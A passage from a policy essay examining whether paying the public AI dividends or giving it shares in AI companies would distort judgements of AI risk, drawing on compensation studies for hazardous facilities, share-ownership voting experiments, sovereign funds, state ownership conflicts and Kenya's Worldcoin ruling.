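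People who expect more benefit from AI tend to see less risk in it, but that correlation cannot show whether the benefit changed their view of the risk. No published experiment seems to have given people an AI dividend and then asked them how dangerous AI is. Researchers could run one without much difficulty by paying two groups $100 each, telling one that the money came from AI profits and the other that it came from a research grant. A third group would get the grant money and also read that AI companies were making large profits. All three groups would then estimate the chance of a serious AI accident in the next ten years.

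The researchers would not need to know the true risk. If the people paid from AI profits gave lower estimates of it than the people who had only read about the profits, the difference would almost certainly come from the payment rather than from anything they had learned about AI.

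## Communities offered money to accept a hazard

Higher payments usually attract more volunteers to a drug trial. The effect is much less predictable when governments and companies offer towns money to live beside something dangerous or ugly, and the offer sometimes reduces support. These towns resemble the recipients of an AI dividend more closely than trial volunteers do, because in both cases a majority can impose the hazard on everyone else.

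### The Swiss nuclear waste survey

The best-known case is Wolfenschiessen, a Swiss mountain village that was a candidate site for storing low- and medium-level radioactive waste. Frey and Oberholzer-Gee (1997), in *The Cost of Price Incentives*, describe a 1993 survey in which interviewers asked 305 residents whether they would accept the facility, and 50.8% said yes. When the interviewers asked the same people again, adding that the Swiss parliament would pay every resident a yearly sum, support fell to 24.6%.

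The interviewers offered residents different sums, from about $2,000 to $6,500 a year, but the amount had no clear effect on acceptance. When they raised the offer for everyone who had refused, to as much as $8,700, well above a typical month's income, only one person changed their mind. Solving for Pattern's *Crowding-out* (2013) also reports a second survey, of 206 residents, in which support fell from 41.0% to 27.4%.

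At least a quarter of the people in Wolfenschiessen would have accepted the waste without payment but refused it when offered money. Someone worried about undue inducement would have expected the money to increase acceptance.

The order of the questions may partly explain the size of the fall. A woman who has just told an interviewer that she would accept the waste for the good of the country is then asked again, this time with an offer of $4,500. If she says yes again, she may look as if she is doing it for the money. She might have agreed without embarrassment if she had heard only the question with the payment.

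Residents also behaved differently when the decision was real. Wolfenschiessen later voted in favour of the store, after the company planning it had promised the village yearly payments. The waste never came, because voters in the surrounding canton of Nidwalden rejected the plan in 1995 and again in 2002. The village's vote shows that a large payment does not always make residents reject a project, though it does not prove that the money won them over, since there was also a long campaign.

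### Why an offer might reduce support

Frey and Oberholzer-Gee's own explanation is that money displaces civic duty. Swiss nuclear waste has to go somewhere, and a resident may feel that she should do her part if experts think her village is the safest place. Once the government offers to pay, hosting the waste starts to look like a business deal, and she may decide it is a bad one.

Residents could also take the money as a sign of danger, just as people in Cryder's experiments thought better-paid studies were riskier. Or they may take offence because they think somebody is trying to buy them, which is the bribe effect in the strict sense. This differs slightly from displaced duty in that it gives residents a reason to vote no, rather than only removing a reason to vote yes.

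The Swiss data fit poorly with the idea that people were simply haggling, since almost nobody accepted the better offer when it came. They also fit poorly with the idea that people read the payment as a measure of the risk. If they had, $6,500 should have frightened them more than $2,000. When interviewers asked directly, only about 6% of residents thought that generous compensation indicated a higher risk. In *What Money Can't Buy* (2012), Michael Sandel reports that 83% of those who rejected the money explained that they could not be bribed. That fits the bribe effect, but people might also say this to look good to an interviewer, or because their sense of duty had been displaced.

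Economists have a small model of the conflict between money and duty. Simora, Frondel and Vance (2018), in *Does Financial Compensation Increase the Acceptance of Power Lines?*, adapt it from the Swiss paper. A resident chooses how much support *s* to give a project so as to maximise

*p*(*s*) × (*b* − *e* + *r*) + *m*(*s*, *r*) − *c*(*s*)

Here *p* is the chance that the project goes ahead, *b* is her benefit from it, *e* is the harm it does her, and *r* is the payment. Her moral satisfaction from supporting the project is *m*, and the cost of taking part is *c*. A higher payment makes the project more attractive to her but may reduce *m*. Her support falls if, for each extra bit of support, the payment reduces her moral satisfaction by more than it increases the money she can expect.

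The model makes the Swiss result less surprising. Suppose a resident's vote has a 1-in-500 chance of deciding a local referendum. A payment of €500 a year then adds only €1 a year to the expected value of voting yes. If the offer takes away even €2 worth of her satisfaction at having done her duty, it pushes her towards no. In a national vote, where her chance might be 1 in 10 million, $1,000 would add a hundredth of a cent. Feelings about the money, whether warm or resentful, could therefore easily affect her vote more than the money itself.

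### German power lines

Simora and colleagues tested the model on 6,568 German households. They asked each household how it would vote in an imaginary referendum on new overhead power lines nearby, which Germany needs to carry wind power south. A control group heard nothing about payment. They told other households either that their community would get €100, €250 or €500 a year per household to spend on nature and landscape, or that their own household would get the same amount in cash.

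| Yearly payment | Voted yes, money to the community | Voted yes, money to the household |
|---|---|---|
| €100 | 64.7% | 62.0% |
| €250 | 64.6% | 61.4% |
| €500 | 67.7% | 64.4% |

In the control group, 66.8% voted yes. The community payments had no statistically significant effect. Household payments of €100 and €250 lowered support by about five percentage points. The fall at €500 was smaller and could have been due to chance.

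This is stronger evidence than the Swiss survey that an offer can backfire, because each household answered only once and saw a randomly assigned version. But the effect is about a fifth as large, and it was no longer statistically significant when the researchers excluded city dwellers, who are the least likely to have pylons built near them. Some people who rejected the cash may have been expressing an opinion about payments in general.

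People who had been offered money and voted no could pick several reasons from a list. Only 10% thought the offer was too low, while more than half did not want to spoil the landscape and 37% took the payment as a bad sign about the project. The 37% figure seems to support the danger explanation much more strongly than the Swiss survey did, but that explanation cannot easily account for why only household cash reduced support. People offered community money picked the same reason about as often, yet community money did not significantly lower support. Displaced duty or offence at a bribe explains this difference better, because a cheque to one's own household is more like being bought than a grant for the local woods is.

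### When payment helps and when it doesn't

The United States government wanted to bury the country's most dangerous nuclear waste at Yucca Mountain, about 90 miles from Las Vegas. *Public Attitudes toward Siting a High-Level Nuclear Waste Repository in Nevada* (Kunreuther, Easterling and colleagues, 1990) reports a survey of 1,001 people in Nevada, which found that offering residents yearly payments did not significantly reduce opposition. Opposition depended on how serious people thought the risk to future generations was and whether they trusted the Department of Energy to run the site safely.

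Howard Kunreuther and Douglas Easterling later reviewed other American cases and concluded that compensation had worked better for ordinary facilities such as landfills than for nuclear waste. This makes sense if people see some risks as nuisances that money can offset and others as threats that money cannot address. A town can spend a grant on covering up the smell of a landfill, but no grant would protect residents' grandchildren from a leaking repository. People who think advanced AI might kill everyone presumably see it as a threat that money cannot address, while people who worry mainly about their electricity bills may see it as a nuisance that can be offset.

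Systematic evidence is scarce, despite the fame of the Swiss survey. A 2012 literature review by the psychologist Emma ter Mors and her colleagues found little empirical research on whether compensation works and practically none on the psychology behind it, according to Leiden University's *Host community compensation*. The team then ran its own experiments, mostly about storing carbon dioxide underground. *Community compensation for hosting a CCS site* (ter Mors, 2014) reports that both the public and local politicians preferred a compensation fund, or help for the local economy, to cash for individual households.

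Her team also found that wording could make the same money more acceptable. People disliked a sum paid to local government, but responded better and felt less negative emotion when the researchers suggested spending it on safety elsewhere, such as a traffic light at a dangerous crossroads. Yet a traffic light would not make carbon dioxide any less likely to escape. A critic of inducements should find this more troubling than the Swiss result, because a developer could use the same technique to make residents feel better about a hazard without making it any safer.

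### Wind farms and the word "bribe"

British wind-farm developers commonly offer nearby communities a fund for local projects or lower energy bills, and the country's newspapers often call this bribery. In 2014 Benjamin Walker and two colleagues published an experiment on how that accusation affects support. They asked 311 people in the seaside town of Exmouth about a possible offshore wind farm. Some read only about the wind farm, some also read about the likely benefits for the community, and others read about the benefits and were told that critics saw them as a bribe. Reading about the benefits raised support, but not when people were also told about the accusation.

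Unlike in Wolfenschiessen, the offer of money in Exmouth did not backfire by itself. One difference is that the benefits there went mainly to the community. Another is that few people fear that a wind farm will poison them.

In *Community benefits or community bribes?* (2017), a follow-up study in nearby Torbay, Walker, Russel and Kurz looked for ways to neutralise the accusation of bribery. Everyone who read about the benefits also read that some people called them a bribe. Half were told that developers offered the money voluntarily, and half that developers were following government policy. Benefits required by policy produced significantly more support than voluntary benefits or no benefits, while voluntary benefits produced no more support than none.

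People thought that the wind farm would do them more good when the government required the payment, although the description of the benefits was otherwise the same. Walker and colleagues suggest that people doubted whether a developer would volunteer a good deal, or suspected that the damage must be large if one was on offer. The researchers also measured how far people saw the money as a bribe, but this did not account for the different responses to compulsory and voluntary payments.

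Some respondents also saw a quotation from a developer. Support was lowest, slightly below the level with no benefits, when the developer had volunteered the money and insisted it was just being a good neighbour. That dip could easily be due to chance, since only 229 people (13% of those contacted) returned usable questionnaires, and they were spread over seven versions. The comparison between voluntary and compulsory payments is more reliable because it drew on more people, but it still comes from one part of the English coast.

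If the Torbay result carries over to AI, a dividend funded by a compulsory levy, as in Sanders's bill, would raise acceptance of AI more than a gift such as Musk's SpaceX shares. That would be awkward for critics who worry about inducement mainly when a company pays, because a law can make a payment look trustworthy without making the technology any safer.

### Compensation and bribery

Mike Hannis and Kate Rawles ask whether paying towns that might host Britain's nuclear waste is compensation or bribery. Compensation makes up for a loss. A bribe, in the ordinary sense, gets someone to ignore the grounds on which they have a duty to decide, as when a builder pays a planning officer to approve an unsafe block of flats.

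One can often tell whether a payment is closer to compensation or to a payment for consent by asking whether the town would still get it if it had no power to refuse the project. A developer that promises to make up any fall in house prices is compensating people, and would owe them the money even if a court had forced the project on the town. If a developer instead offers every household $5,000 and the offer expires on the day of the vote, it is paying for the vote. Most real packages fall between these two. *Acceptance, acceptability and environmental justice* questions the habit of justifying wind-farm benefits by whether they speed up planning permission. If residents are owed the money because they live with the turbines, they are owed it whether or not it makes them more cooperative.

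Calling a payment a bribe can also insult the people who accept it. In 1995 the Mescalero Apache of New Mexico voted to host a temporary store for spent nuclear fuel, and they stood to receive a great deal of money for it. Opponents called this bribing a poor community, but the Mescalero were entitled to weigh the costs and benefits themselves, and assuming that poverty had left them unable to do so would have been patronising.

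That reply is weaker when other people bear part of the risk. The village of Butte, Nebraska, supported a store for low-level radioactive waste that came with compensation for the village, while neighbouring communities and the surrounding county strongly opposed it, according to Probe International's *Protecting Communities and Individuals When Siting a Nuclear Waste Disposal Facility* (1996). The money may not explain Butte's support. The same report describes a similar split in Alberta, where 77% of voters in the town of Riley would have accepted a hazardous waste plant and most residents of the surrounding county voted against it. Host towns may also expect jobs or know more about the facility. Whatever their reasons, Butte's residents could not consent on behalf of neighbouring farmers, who were not due to receive the compensation.

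### Data centres

Towns across the United States now face a similar choice about the data centres that train and run AI models. TechRadar's *69% of Americans oppose local AI data centers in 2026 poll* (2026) reports that more than 530 counties and municipalities have restricted or banned the centres. President Trump has told these communities that they are choosing to be "backwards and poor" and that data centres would bring them jobs and far lower taxes.

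A developer's payment in Saline Township, Michigan, is hard to interpret because it followed a lawsuit. In September 2025 the township board voted 4–1 against rezoning farmland for a data centre planned by the developer, Related Digital. The company sued, the board settled the next month, and the project, which turned out to be for OpenAI and Oracle, went ahead. Related Digital agreed to contribute about $14 million, most of it to fire departments and farmland preservation. Opponents had objected to the loss of farmland and to the strain on water and electricity supplies, but the money did not address the strain on supplies.

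Saline's board chose a settlement that included $14 million over an expensive lawsuit that it might lose, a pressure that no survey respondent in Wolfenschiessen faced. Only a few officials made the decision. For both reasons, the town's apparent change of mind is very weak evidence of whether the payment changed residents' views.

Other developers and politicians have tried to reduce the harm instead of paying residents to accept it. News Ghana's *Seven In Ten Americans Now Oppose Nearby Data Centers* reports that the investor Kevin O'Leary agreed to roughly halve a 40,000-acre project beside the Great Salt Lake in Utah and return excess water to the lake. TechRadar notes that Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, an early supporter of data centres, has introduced a bill that would make their operators cover the extra electricity and water costs. A resident who drops her objection because her utility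 bills will no longer rise has not been bribed, since her reason for objecting is gone.

Opposition to local data centres has grown quickly. In polls for the news site Heatmap, the share of voters who would oppose one nearby rose from 42% in September 2025 to 51% in February 2026 and 71% in May, according to News Ghana, and TechRadar reports 75% in August. Gallup found in May that seven in ten Americans were opposed, and that 48% of all Americans were strongly opposed (Jones, 2026, *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*). In Pennsylvania, opposition rose from 68% to 74% between February and July, and only 16% were in favour (WPSU, 2026, *New poll finds opposition to data centers is growing among Pa. voters*).

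A national poll by Quinnipiac University in the autumn found that about 73% of voters opposed building a data center in their community. WSHU's *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds* (2026) reports that 85% of Democrats, about 76% of independents and 55% of Republicans were opposed. Quinnipiac's analyst attributed the opposition largely to the environment, noise and energy use. Rasmussen Reports' *57% Would Oppose Local Data Center Construction*, published on 23 November, gives the most recent figure. It is lower, but that may reflect a different sample or wording, and one poll is too little to show that opposition has started to fall.

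These figures are for data centres with no payment attached, so they don't show whether money would help. They do suggest that payment would not reduce support as much as it did in Switzerland. Half the residents of Wolfenschiessen were willing to take the waste for nothing, and payment could put them off. Only about one Pennsylvania voter in six supports a local data centre, so an offer that offended every supporter could lower support by at most 16 percentage points. There is also less civic duty for payment to undermine, because Switzerland had to put its existing waste somewhere, whereas a Pennsylvania resident may see no duty to help a technology company expand.

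### From a town to a national dividend

The bribe effect is less likely with a national AI dividend than with any of these offers. The Swiss interviewers asked people to accept a hazard and then offered them money for it, whereas the dividends proposed in 2026 don't ask people to accept anything in return. Villagers who felt insulted could also vote to keep the waste out, an option no town has with AI. A yearly payment from a public fund may come to feel like a pension, which few people regard as a bribe. The effect would be more likely if a company made the payment and its critics called it a bribe.

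The wind-farm and power-line results come from people imagining projects that nobody had proposed for their area, and the Swiss case shows how far such answers can be from a later vote. People lose nothing by turning down imaginary money. They may also underestimate how much they would mind losing a real dividend after five years, when they would have to cut their household budget without it, and a survey taken before a town has been paid cannot measure that reaction.

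Most of this research also did not ask people to estimate the risk before and after an offer, so a change in support may not reflect a change in perceived risk. Support for a power line can fall because people think it more dangerous, or because they resent the payment without thinking the line any more dangerous. The higher support for compulsory wind-farm benefits could likewise come from people who now underrated the drawbacks or from people who correctly expected to gain.

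## Whether owning a share changes political judgement

A village that takes a fixed yearly payment for storing nuclear waste gets the same sum however well the waste company does, whereas a shareholder does better when the company does. A public stake in AI companies could therefore give people a lasting reason to oppose anything that costs those companies money. Some supporters see this as part of the appeal. One argument for President Trump's proposed government stake, which Hale (2026) reports in *'It would make 'em rich'*, is that once Americans can benefit from AI's success they "will like it better".

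Hamilton Nolan, an American labour journalist, fears the same outcome. Writing about the Sanders bill in June 2026, he listed four worries about AI: extreme inequality, lost jobs and weaker unions, the decline of independent thought, and a superintelligence that enslaves humanity. Giving the public half the shares would reduce inequality, he argued, but it would also give people a reason to stop worrying about the other three, because AI companies earn more by automating jobs and building more capable systems. He thinks the bill could give the industry its "greatest and most permanent public relations coup". To show that investing can override a person's politics, he gives the example of trustees of union pension funds, which have to earn their returns from companies that may be fighting unions.

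Ethan Zuckerman, an American media scholar, made a similar argument about governments in Prospect in August 2026. A government with hundreds of billions of dollars in AI shares would want the companies to succeed and would hesitate to regulate them aggressively. Sam Altman might therefore see 5% of OpenAI as cheap insurance against regulation. This is plausible, because if a company's owners feared a law that would cut its value by a quarter, giving away 5% of the company would roughly pay for itself by making the law 20 percentage points less likely. But Altman may not be so keen. *Silicon Valley Socialism* (Cameron, 2026) cites a Washington Sun report that Altman privately rejected the idea of a government stake.

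Both arguments describe a change in people's interests, so neither requires anyone to misjudge a risk, but both assume that safety rules hurt profits. Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026) says this could happen if the rules delay new models.

### How much a shareholder would lose

Nolan calls the public's interest in AI profits an illusion, because the federal government can tax OpenAI or create money, and doesn't need share prices to rise in order to pay people. This is true of the government but less true of a citizen under the Sanders bill, whose cheque would shrink if the shares fell, unless Congress made up the difference.

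The table shows an estimate of what she would lose if a strict safety law cut the value of AI companies by a fifth. The last row is for a fund as large as Sanders's that held the whole American stock market. Zuckerman notes that seven technology companies with large AI investments make up about a third of the S&P 500 index, so the estimate assumes that a third of the fund falls by a fifth and the rest keeps its value.

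| Holding | Value per person | Loss per person |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of OpenAI | $125 | $25 |
| Two SpaceX shares | $255 per child | $51 per child |
| Sanders fund | about $20,600 | about $4,100, or $200 a year off the dividend |
| Broad fund of the same size | about $20,600 | about $1,400, or $70 a year off the dividend |

Even $200 a year is small compared with a serious risk. A worker who earns $50,000 would come out ahead, even after losing the $200, if the law cut her yearly chance of losing a year's pay by more than 0.4 percentage points. At the $10 million that regulators use for a statistical life, the same would be true if it cut her yearly chance of dying by more than 1 in 50,000. And because one vote rarely decides the outcome, voting for the law would cost her almost nothing. If owning a stake stopped her from objecting, it would probably be by changing how she thought about AI,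 since the money alone gives her little reason to change sides.

### Giving voters shares

In *Valuing Peace*, Jha and Shayo (2019) tested whether owning shares changes how people vote. About six weeks before Israel's election of March 2015, they recruited 1,345 Jewish Israeli voters and assigned 309 of them to a control group. They offered the other 1,036 either shares or vouchers for buying shares, worth about $50 or $100. Most of the assets tracked Israeli or Palestinian companies and indices. Each week, participants could buy or sell up to a tenth of their holding, and they lost that tenth if they did not enter a decision.

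The researchers ran their political surveys separately so that participants would not guess the purpose. When they later asked participants what the study might teach researchers, only one mentioned the election.

| Voted for | Control group | Offered shares |
|---|---|---|
| Left-wing parties, which wanted to restart peace talks | 24.8% | 30.9% |
| Right-wing parties, which were sceptical of talks | 35.8% | 31.2% |

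The rise in the left's vote was statistically significant, but the fall in the right's vote narrowly missed significance. Jha and Shayo had recruited extra centrist voters, who change their minds more easily. When they adjusted the figures to match the real electorate, the left gained about four points and the right lost about five.

Jha and Shayo tested whether participants had simply voted to protect the value of their shares, since Israeli and Palestinian share prices tend to rise when peace looks more likely. They made a third of the investors sell everything the weekend before the election, and these people's votes shifted at least as much as those of people who still held shares. A $50 holding also had almost as much effect as a $100 one. Investors had become more willing to accept specific concessions, such as dividing Jerusalem, and more inclined to think that a peace deal would help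 Israel's economy. The effect on their voting intentions was still there a year later.

This evidence weakens Nolan's explanation, because a change of interest cannot account for a shift among people who had already sold. It still supports his conclusion fairly well. If a holding worth less than a day's average wage can change votes by making people think more about the economy, small AI gifts might do so too. Jha and Shayo also warn that they cannot rule out a direct effect of self-interest when the stakes are larger.

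The direction of the effect is harder to apply to AI shares. Owning shares made Israelis pay more attention to the danger of war, because war is bad for banks and telephone companies. Disasters threaten the value of an AI developer's shares, but so do safety laws, which may seem the more immediate threat. Jha and Shayo say they would expect less support for peace if they had given people large stakes in companies that benefit from conflict. Shares in a single AI company are more like those stakes than like shares in the Tel Aviv index.

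For *How Markets Shape Values and Political Preferences* (2021), Margalit and Shayo ran a similar experiment with about 2,700 adults in England, most of whom had never bought shares. Over six weeks, some invested £50 of real money in companies such as Apple and Rolls-Royce. Others invested pretend money, or put money into assets that tracked the results of American baseball teams.

*How financial markets shape social values and political views*, the researchers' own summary on VoxEU, reports that people with real shares moved to the right on inequality, redistribution and the role of luck in success, by 11–14% of the gap between Labour and Conservative voters. They also moved to the right on market regulation and taxation, and were 7.5 percentage points more likely to support letting people invest their national insurance savings in shares, up from roughly 24%. Pretend money and baseball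 had no clear effect, which suggests that the excitement of betting was not the cause. Investment returns also made little difference. Investors had become more confident that ordinary people could succeed in the stock market, which may have made them trust markets more generally.

The result on market regulation is the closest any experiment has come to supporting Nolan. But someone can want lower taxes on share sales and still want the government to ban a dangerous product, and Margalit and Shayo do not report asking about product safety.

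American conservatives had hoped for this kind of shift. *How do Markets Shape Preferences* (Margalit and Shayo, 2017), an early draft of the English study, recounts George W. Bush's attempt to let workers invest part of their Social Security contributions in shares. The activist Grover Norquist expected the policy to make the Republicans a "true and permanent majority". Proponents of this "investor class" theory expected the effect to be stronger in people who picked their own shares than in people with a retirement account, because they were more involved, and Norquist thought it was stronger above $5,000.

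If they were right, most AI dividends would have a weaker effect than these experiments, which made people think about their investments every week. Someone who gets a yearly cheque from a public fund has no decisions to make. The SpaceX gift is closer to the experiments, since a parent can look up the share price every day, but she can do little about it for the first few years.

### Rebates that people barely noticed

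Mildenberger, Lachapelle and colleagues (2022) studied a regular payment that involved no trading. In 2019 Canada's federal government imposed a carbon tax in several provinces and refunded the revenue to households through their tax returns. About 80% of households got back more than they paid. The researchers surveyed the same Canadians five times between February 2019 and May 2020, before and after the first rebates. Support for carbon pricing in Ontario ended within two percentage points of where it began. In Saskatchewan it rose by five points, to only 32%.

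Only 55% of Ontarians correctly said they had received a rebate, and respondents there estimated it at C$149 on average, when the true average was C$217. The researchers therefore showed half of a group of 605 people a mock-up of their own tax return with the rebate prominently displayed. This did not increase support for the tax, and it made people, especially Conservatives, more likely to believe they were paying more than they got back.

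In Switzerland the rebate was a discount of about five francs a month on health insurance, and 85% of the people surveyed didn't know they received it. Telling them slightly raised support for the existing tax but not for a higher one. In both countries, party loyalty predicted people's opinions much better than the rebates did. In the last Canadian survey, 75% of Liberals in Ontario supported carbon pricing, compared with 32% of Conservatives.

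These results count against the idea that a cheque automatically wins people over. They are weaker evidence about AI dividends, because Canadians also saw a tax at the petrol pump, and the researchers varied what people knew about the rebate, not whether they got one. Canada later began paying the rebate in separate quarterly instalments, which should have been easier to notice, but the tax stayed unpopular and the government scrapped it for consumers in 2025. An AI dividend would come without a visible tax to resent, but party loyalty would still affect how people saw it, and a Republican who dislikes Sanders might dislike his dividend too.

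### Alaska and Norway

Since 1982, Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its Permanent Fund, which the state built up from oil and mining revenue. The payment is now around $1,000. Alaskans are also friendly to the oil industry. In 2014 they voted narrowly to keep a tax cut for oil producers, and in 2020 they rejected a tax increase on them by about 58% to 42%.

The dividend probably does not explain those votes. It depends mainly on the fund's investments around the world, so a bad year for Alaskan oil companies barely affects it. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' AI Wealth Fund Bill Shows That He Doesn't Understand AI* points out that the state also takes money from the fund for its budget. Higher oil taxes would have reduced the need to do that, so a resident who cared only about her dividend had some reason to vote for them. Oil also provides many of Alaska's jobs, and the industry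 campaigned hard against the increase. Texas and North Dakota are also friendly to oil, though neither pays a dividend.

Alaskans do clearly defend the dividend itself. In a 1999 advisory vote, more than 80% opposed letting the government spend some of the fund's earnings. If Americans came to rely on an AI dividend in the same way, a politician who proposed a law that would reduce it might face similar anger, even if people liked AI companies no more than before.

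Norway's sovereign wealth fund holds over $2 trillion, more than $390,000 for each Norwegian, and owns shares in thousands of companies. Norway still licenses oil and gas projects in the Arctic, which Zuckerman cites as an example of a country being reluctant to act against its source of income. Denmark, which has no comparable fund, stopped offering new exploration licences in 2020.

This is only a correlation, and there are good reasons to doubt that the fund is the cause. Norway has far more oil left than Denmark, and had been producing it for about 25 years before the fund received its first deposit in 1996. The state also taxes oil profits at 78% and owns two-thirds of Equinor, the country's main oil company, so it would have a strong interest in drilling even without the fund. Norway has also taxed carbon emissions from offshore drilling since 1991, so its record is mixed.

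Reason complains that Norway has struggled to keep the fund "apolitical", as politicians and the public argue over which companies are ethical enough to own. This is encouraging for anyone worried about Nolan's investor mentality, because it shows that Norwegians have not judged the fund by returns alone. The fund refuses to hold tobacco companies, for example.

### Governments that depend on AI money

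A government funded by wage taxes needs a healthy, educated workforce, and people who pay taxes tend to demand a say in how the government spends them. A government funded by oil depends less on its citizens' work and taxes, and it can use the income to reward supporters and placate critics, so it may be less accountable to the public. The political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil-rich states tended to be less democratic, but Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo found in 2011, after following countries over many decades, that oil did not generally make them so. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) describes how AI could have a similar effect in a scenario that Carvalho considers unlikely but catastrophic. In it, governments desperate for growth and afraid of falling behind rivals give AI companies separate, lighter rules. Machines later replace most workers, so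 political and economic elites no longer need the public's labour and have little reason to pay for public schools or a basic income.

Carvalho's last step raises a difficulty for the view that AI dividends are bribes, since a government that no longer needed the public would have no reason to bribe it. It also suggests an argument for giving people shares early. Elites could cancel a discretionary payment just when people had lost their wages, but they would at least have to break property law to take away shares that people already owned.

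The United States is a long way from this. Even the Sanders fund's $350 billion a year would equal only about 7% of federal revenue, and most or all of it would go to the public. But a government can become protective of an industry without owning any of it. Ireland relies on a few American technology and drug companies for much of its corporation tax. It spent years in court arguing that Apple did not owe it €13 billion in tax, until 2024, when the EU's top court ordered Apple to pay. A country that attracted large AI data centres could become similarly reluctant to upset their owners.

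### Regulating a company the state part owns

The American government already has a conflict of interest over AI chip sales to China. Mint's *'Maybe I should do it'* describes a January 2026 rule under which officials approve certain sales case by case and the government takes a share of the proceeds, which Mint puts at 15–20%. Officials are supposed to block sales that endanger national security, but the Treasury loses revenue each time they refuse one.

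In November 2026 Trump said it was "probably not too late" for the government to take a stake in Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, though he announced no plan. IBTimes UK's *Trump Floats US Government Stake in NVIDIA* notes that the government would then be setting export controls that affect the value of its own shares. It already holds stakes in 41 companies, by the Cato Institute's count. Tad DeHaven, an analyst there, compared the government to a referee with an interest in the teams in CBS News's *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. He worries partly that the government will favour its own companies over their competitors. In AI, it could set strict safety rules for one developer and lenient ones for another that was just as dangerous.

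Evidence from full public ownership supports the concern. The political scientists David Konisky and Manuel Teodoro compared public and private power plants, hospitals and water utilities in the United States, and found that the public ones broke environmental laws more often and that regulators were less likely to penalise them. The comparison is loose, because a 5% shareholding is a much weaker tie than full ownership and these facilities mostly belonged to local governments that other agencies had to police.

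Norway has managed better with Equinor, formerly Statoil, by separating the company, the ministry that sets oil policy and the regulators. After a serious gas blowout on Statoil's Snorre A platform in 2004, the safety regulator found widespread failures, and the company accepted a fine of 80 million kroner even though the state owned most of it. But Norway had built these institutions over three decades, whereas DeHaven describes the American stakes as improvised and says Congress did not approve them.

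### Designs that would weaken the conflict

Sanders could answer Nolan that his fund would bring control as well as money. Reason reports that he wants the government to have equal representation on each company's board, as well as the power to vote its shares. Cameron replies that a state can use its shares to regulate companies or spend the proceeds, but cannot keep doing both. Technology companies pay very small dividends, so the fund would have to sell shares to pay out 5% a year. If it sold 5% of its holding every year, its stake would fall from 50% to about 30% after ten years and 18% after twenty.

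The government could avoid this with a "golden share", which carries a veto regardless of how many other shares the holder owns. It already has one in U.S. Steel. A veto would let the commission that manages the fund stop a dangerous model, but wouldn't give it any particular reason to do so. A president whose voters liked their dividends might nominate commissioners who would protect the dividends. The law could reduce this problem by leaving safety to an independent authority that ignores the fund's returns. Cameron would ask why the government needs shares for that, since Congress can regulate companies the government doesn't own.

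Spreading the money across the whole economy would weaken the tie to AI companies. In the table above, it reduces the yearly loss caused by a strict law from $200 to $70. It would also give the public shares in banks, hospitals and airlines, which could lose a lot in an AI disaster, so the fund's owners would have a financial reason to want AI to be safe. This is closer to what Jha and Shayo gave their Israeli voters. However, spreading the money would weaken the tie less than it would have a few years ago. Invesco's *AI in sovereign portfolios*, based on interviews with 144 investment professionals at sovereign wealth funds and central banks, warns that a broad index is now a large implicit bet on a few technology companies. Selling AI shares to buy others would also give up the votes that Sanders wants.

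Nolan would prefer that the government regulate AI companies strictly and tax them heavily. The main advantage of this approach is probably that it avoids telling every American that she is an investor. But the government would still have an interest in AI profits. The 21% corporate tax already entitles the US Treasury to a larger share of a company's taxable profits than Altman's 5% stake would.

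Tobacco shows how such an interest can affect a government that owns no shares. American states sued cigarette makers over the cost of treating smokers, and in 1998 the companies agreed to pay them billions of dollars a year. In 2003, an Illinois judge required Philip Morris to post a $12 billion bond to appeal against a verdict in another case. Dozens of states asked the court to reduce the bond because they feared that a bankrupt company would stop paying them. Yet their interest in the companies' survival did not stop states from continuing to raise cigarette taxes and ban smoking in bars and restaurants.

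The last reply is that shareholders still bear the risk. An American with $20,600 in a public fund would lose everything else she values if AI killed her, so she has as much reason as before to want to prevent it. This reply is strong for large risks, and it fits the arithmetic above, in which a small reduction in her chance of dying outweighs her lost dividend. It is weaker for harms that fall mostly on other people, such as translators who lose their jobs or foreigners who own none of the shares.

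A citizen who owns a share has every reason to care about a future in which everyone is dead, but the people managing her money have less reason to consider it. A fund manager whose job is to maximise returns compares futures in which the shares are worth a lot with futures in which they are worth little. He gives hardly any weight to a future in which nobody is left to hold the shares or complain about the loss. A commission investing on the citizen's behalf might therefore ignore the risk of extinction unless the law required it to consider that risk.

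## Rulings against paying people for iris scans

A Kenyan judge and Brazil's data protection authority have both ruled against a company that gave people cryptocurrency for iris scans, partly because they thought the payment undermined consent. No court has had to decide whether an AI dividend is an undue inducement, because nobody has paid one yet.

Tools for Humanity, which Sam Altman of OpenAI co-founded, runs World, called Worldcoin until 2024. Free Malaysia Today's *Brazil bans Sam Altman's Tools for Humanity from paying for iris scans* (2025) describes World as an attempt to build a global identity system. A person looks into a metal sphere called the Orb, which photographs their irises. Software turns the pattern into a code and checks it against earlier codes, so that nobody can register twice. The person then gets a digital identity, the World ID, and in most countries some of the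 project's own tokens.

World presents the ID as proof that its holder is a unique human, which it says is useful as AI advances, according to CriptoFácil's *Worldcoin alega desinformação após suspensão de coleta de íris no Brasil*. When the project launched in July 2023, Altman and his co-founder Alex Blania wrote that it might eventually show a path to a universal basic income funded by AI. Anyone paying such an income would need to stop people from collecting it twice, which the scan is meant to do.

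### The Kenyan judgment

In 2023, Kenyans who agreed to an iris scan received 25 tokens worth about 7,000 shillings, or roughly $50. More than 350,000 people registered within a week of the launch, about a quarter of all World users, according to CIPIT's *Kenya High Court's Worldcoin Determination*, a commentary from Strathmore University in Nairobi. The government suspended the project in early August. The data protection commissioner's office had said that paying for scans "borders on inducement", according to JURIST's *Kenya High Court halts Worldcoin data processing amid privacy concerns* (2023).

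Five legal and human rights groups took the company to court, and the commissioner supported them. Justice Roselyne Aburili of the High Court of Kenya ruled mostly in their favour on 5 May 2025 in *Republic v Tools for Humanity Corporation (US) & 8 others* (2025). Kenya's Data Protection Act of 2019 defines consent as an "express, unequivocal, free, specific and informed indication" of a person's wishes. Under the regulations, consent is not free if, for example, withdrawing it leaves the person worse off, or if one agreement covers several purposes.

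Tools for Humanity replied that people had taken part voluntarily and with informed consent, and that it had not paid for data in ordinary currency. The evidence for informed consent was weak. Government investigators had found that some Worldcoin staff installed the app for users, accepted the terms on their behalf and scanned their eyes without properly explaining why. The commissioner told the court that the company's form asked people to agree to several uses of their data at once, including training AI models on iris images. The company also paid its local operators for each person they enrolled.

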